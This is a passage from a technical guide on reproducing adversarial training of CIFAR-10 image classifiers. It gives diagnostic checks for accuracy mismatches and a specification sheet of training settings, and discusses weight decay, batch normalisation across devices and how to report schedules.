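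If clean accuracy matches the original but robust accuracy is several points too low, the first things to check are weight decay and the checkpoint. If robust accuracy is too low and clean accuracy is a few points too high, the training attack is probably too weak. If both are too low, an error in the data or the learning rate is more likely. Debenedetti and colleagues report only the AutoAttack score for their WRN-70-16, so readers cannot apply this check to it.

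The settings in the table interact, so their effects do not simply add. Wong, Rice and Kolter had recommended a step size of 10/255 for one-step training with a short cyclic learning-rate schedule. When they later used it with 200 epochs and sudden cuts in the learning rate, training collapsed, and they had to lower the step size to 7/255. Copying one setting from a paper without the others can make a result worse.

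### A specification sheet

The following sheet lists what another group needs to repeat a PGD-AT run. The right-hand column describes a typical baseline as an example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Training data | CIFAR-10; 49,000 images for training, 1,000 held out, with their index numbers |
| Extra data | None; otherwise the source, the labels and the share of each batch |
| Augmentation | 4-pixel padding, random crop, horizontal flip, all before the attack |
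| Input scaling | Pixels from 0 to 1; mean and standard deviation applied inside the network |
| Network | PreActResNet-18, ReLU, 11.2 million parameters |
| Training attack | Cross-entropy, ε = 8/255, K = 10, α = 2/255, uniform start, one start per image |
| Normalisation mode | Eval during the attack, train during the update |
| Optimiser | SGD, momentum 0.9, no Nesterov |
| Weight decay | 5 × 10⁻⁴ on all parameters |
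| Batch size | 128 on one device |
| Schedule | 200 epochs of 383 updates; learning rate 0.1, divided by ten after epochs 100 and 150 |
| Label smoothing | None |
| Weight averaging | None; otherwise τ, how often it updates, and the source of the normalisation statistics |
| Checkpoint | Highest PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images, checked after every epoch |
| Test | Standard AutoAttack at 8/255 on all 10,000 test images, with the code version |
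| Results | Clean, PGD-20 and AutoAttack accuracy for the best and final checkpoints of every seed |
| Software | Library versions, numerical precision and hardware |
| Files | Code, weights, training logs and per-image test results |

One easily overlooked setting is whether weight decay applies to all parameters or only to some. Rice and colleagues note that a proper penalty leaves out the bias terms and the batch-normalisation parameters, whereas Gowal and colleagues describe theirs as global.

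The number of devices matters because of batch normalisation. Gowal and colleagues split each batch over 32 processor cores, so a batch of 128 puts four images on each core. Statistics from four images are much noisier than those from 128, so the sheet should state whether the devices share batch statistics.

The schedule should give the number of updates as well as epochs, since extra images make "epoch" ambiguous. It should also describe the run that produced the released weights, because a paper and its code can differ, as they did for TRADES. It is safest to have the training program write the sheet at the end of the run, from the values it actually used.
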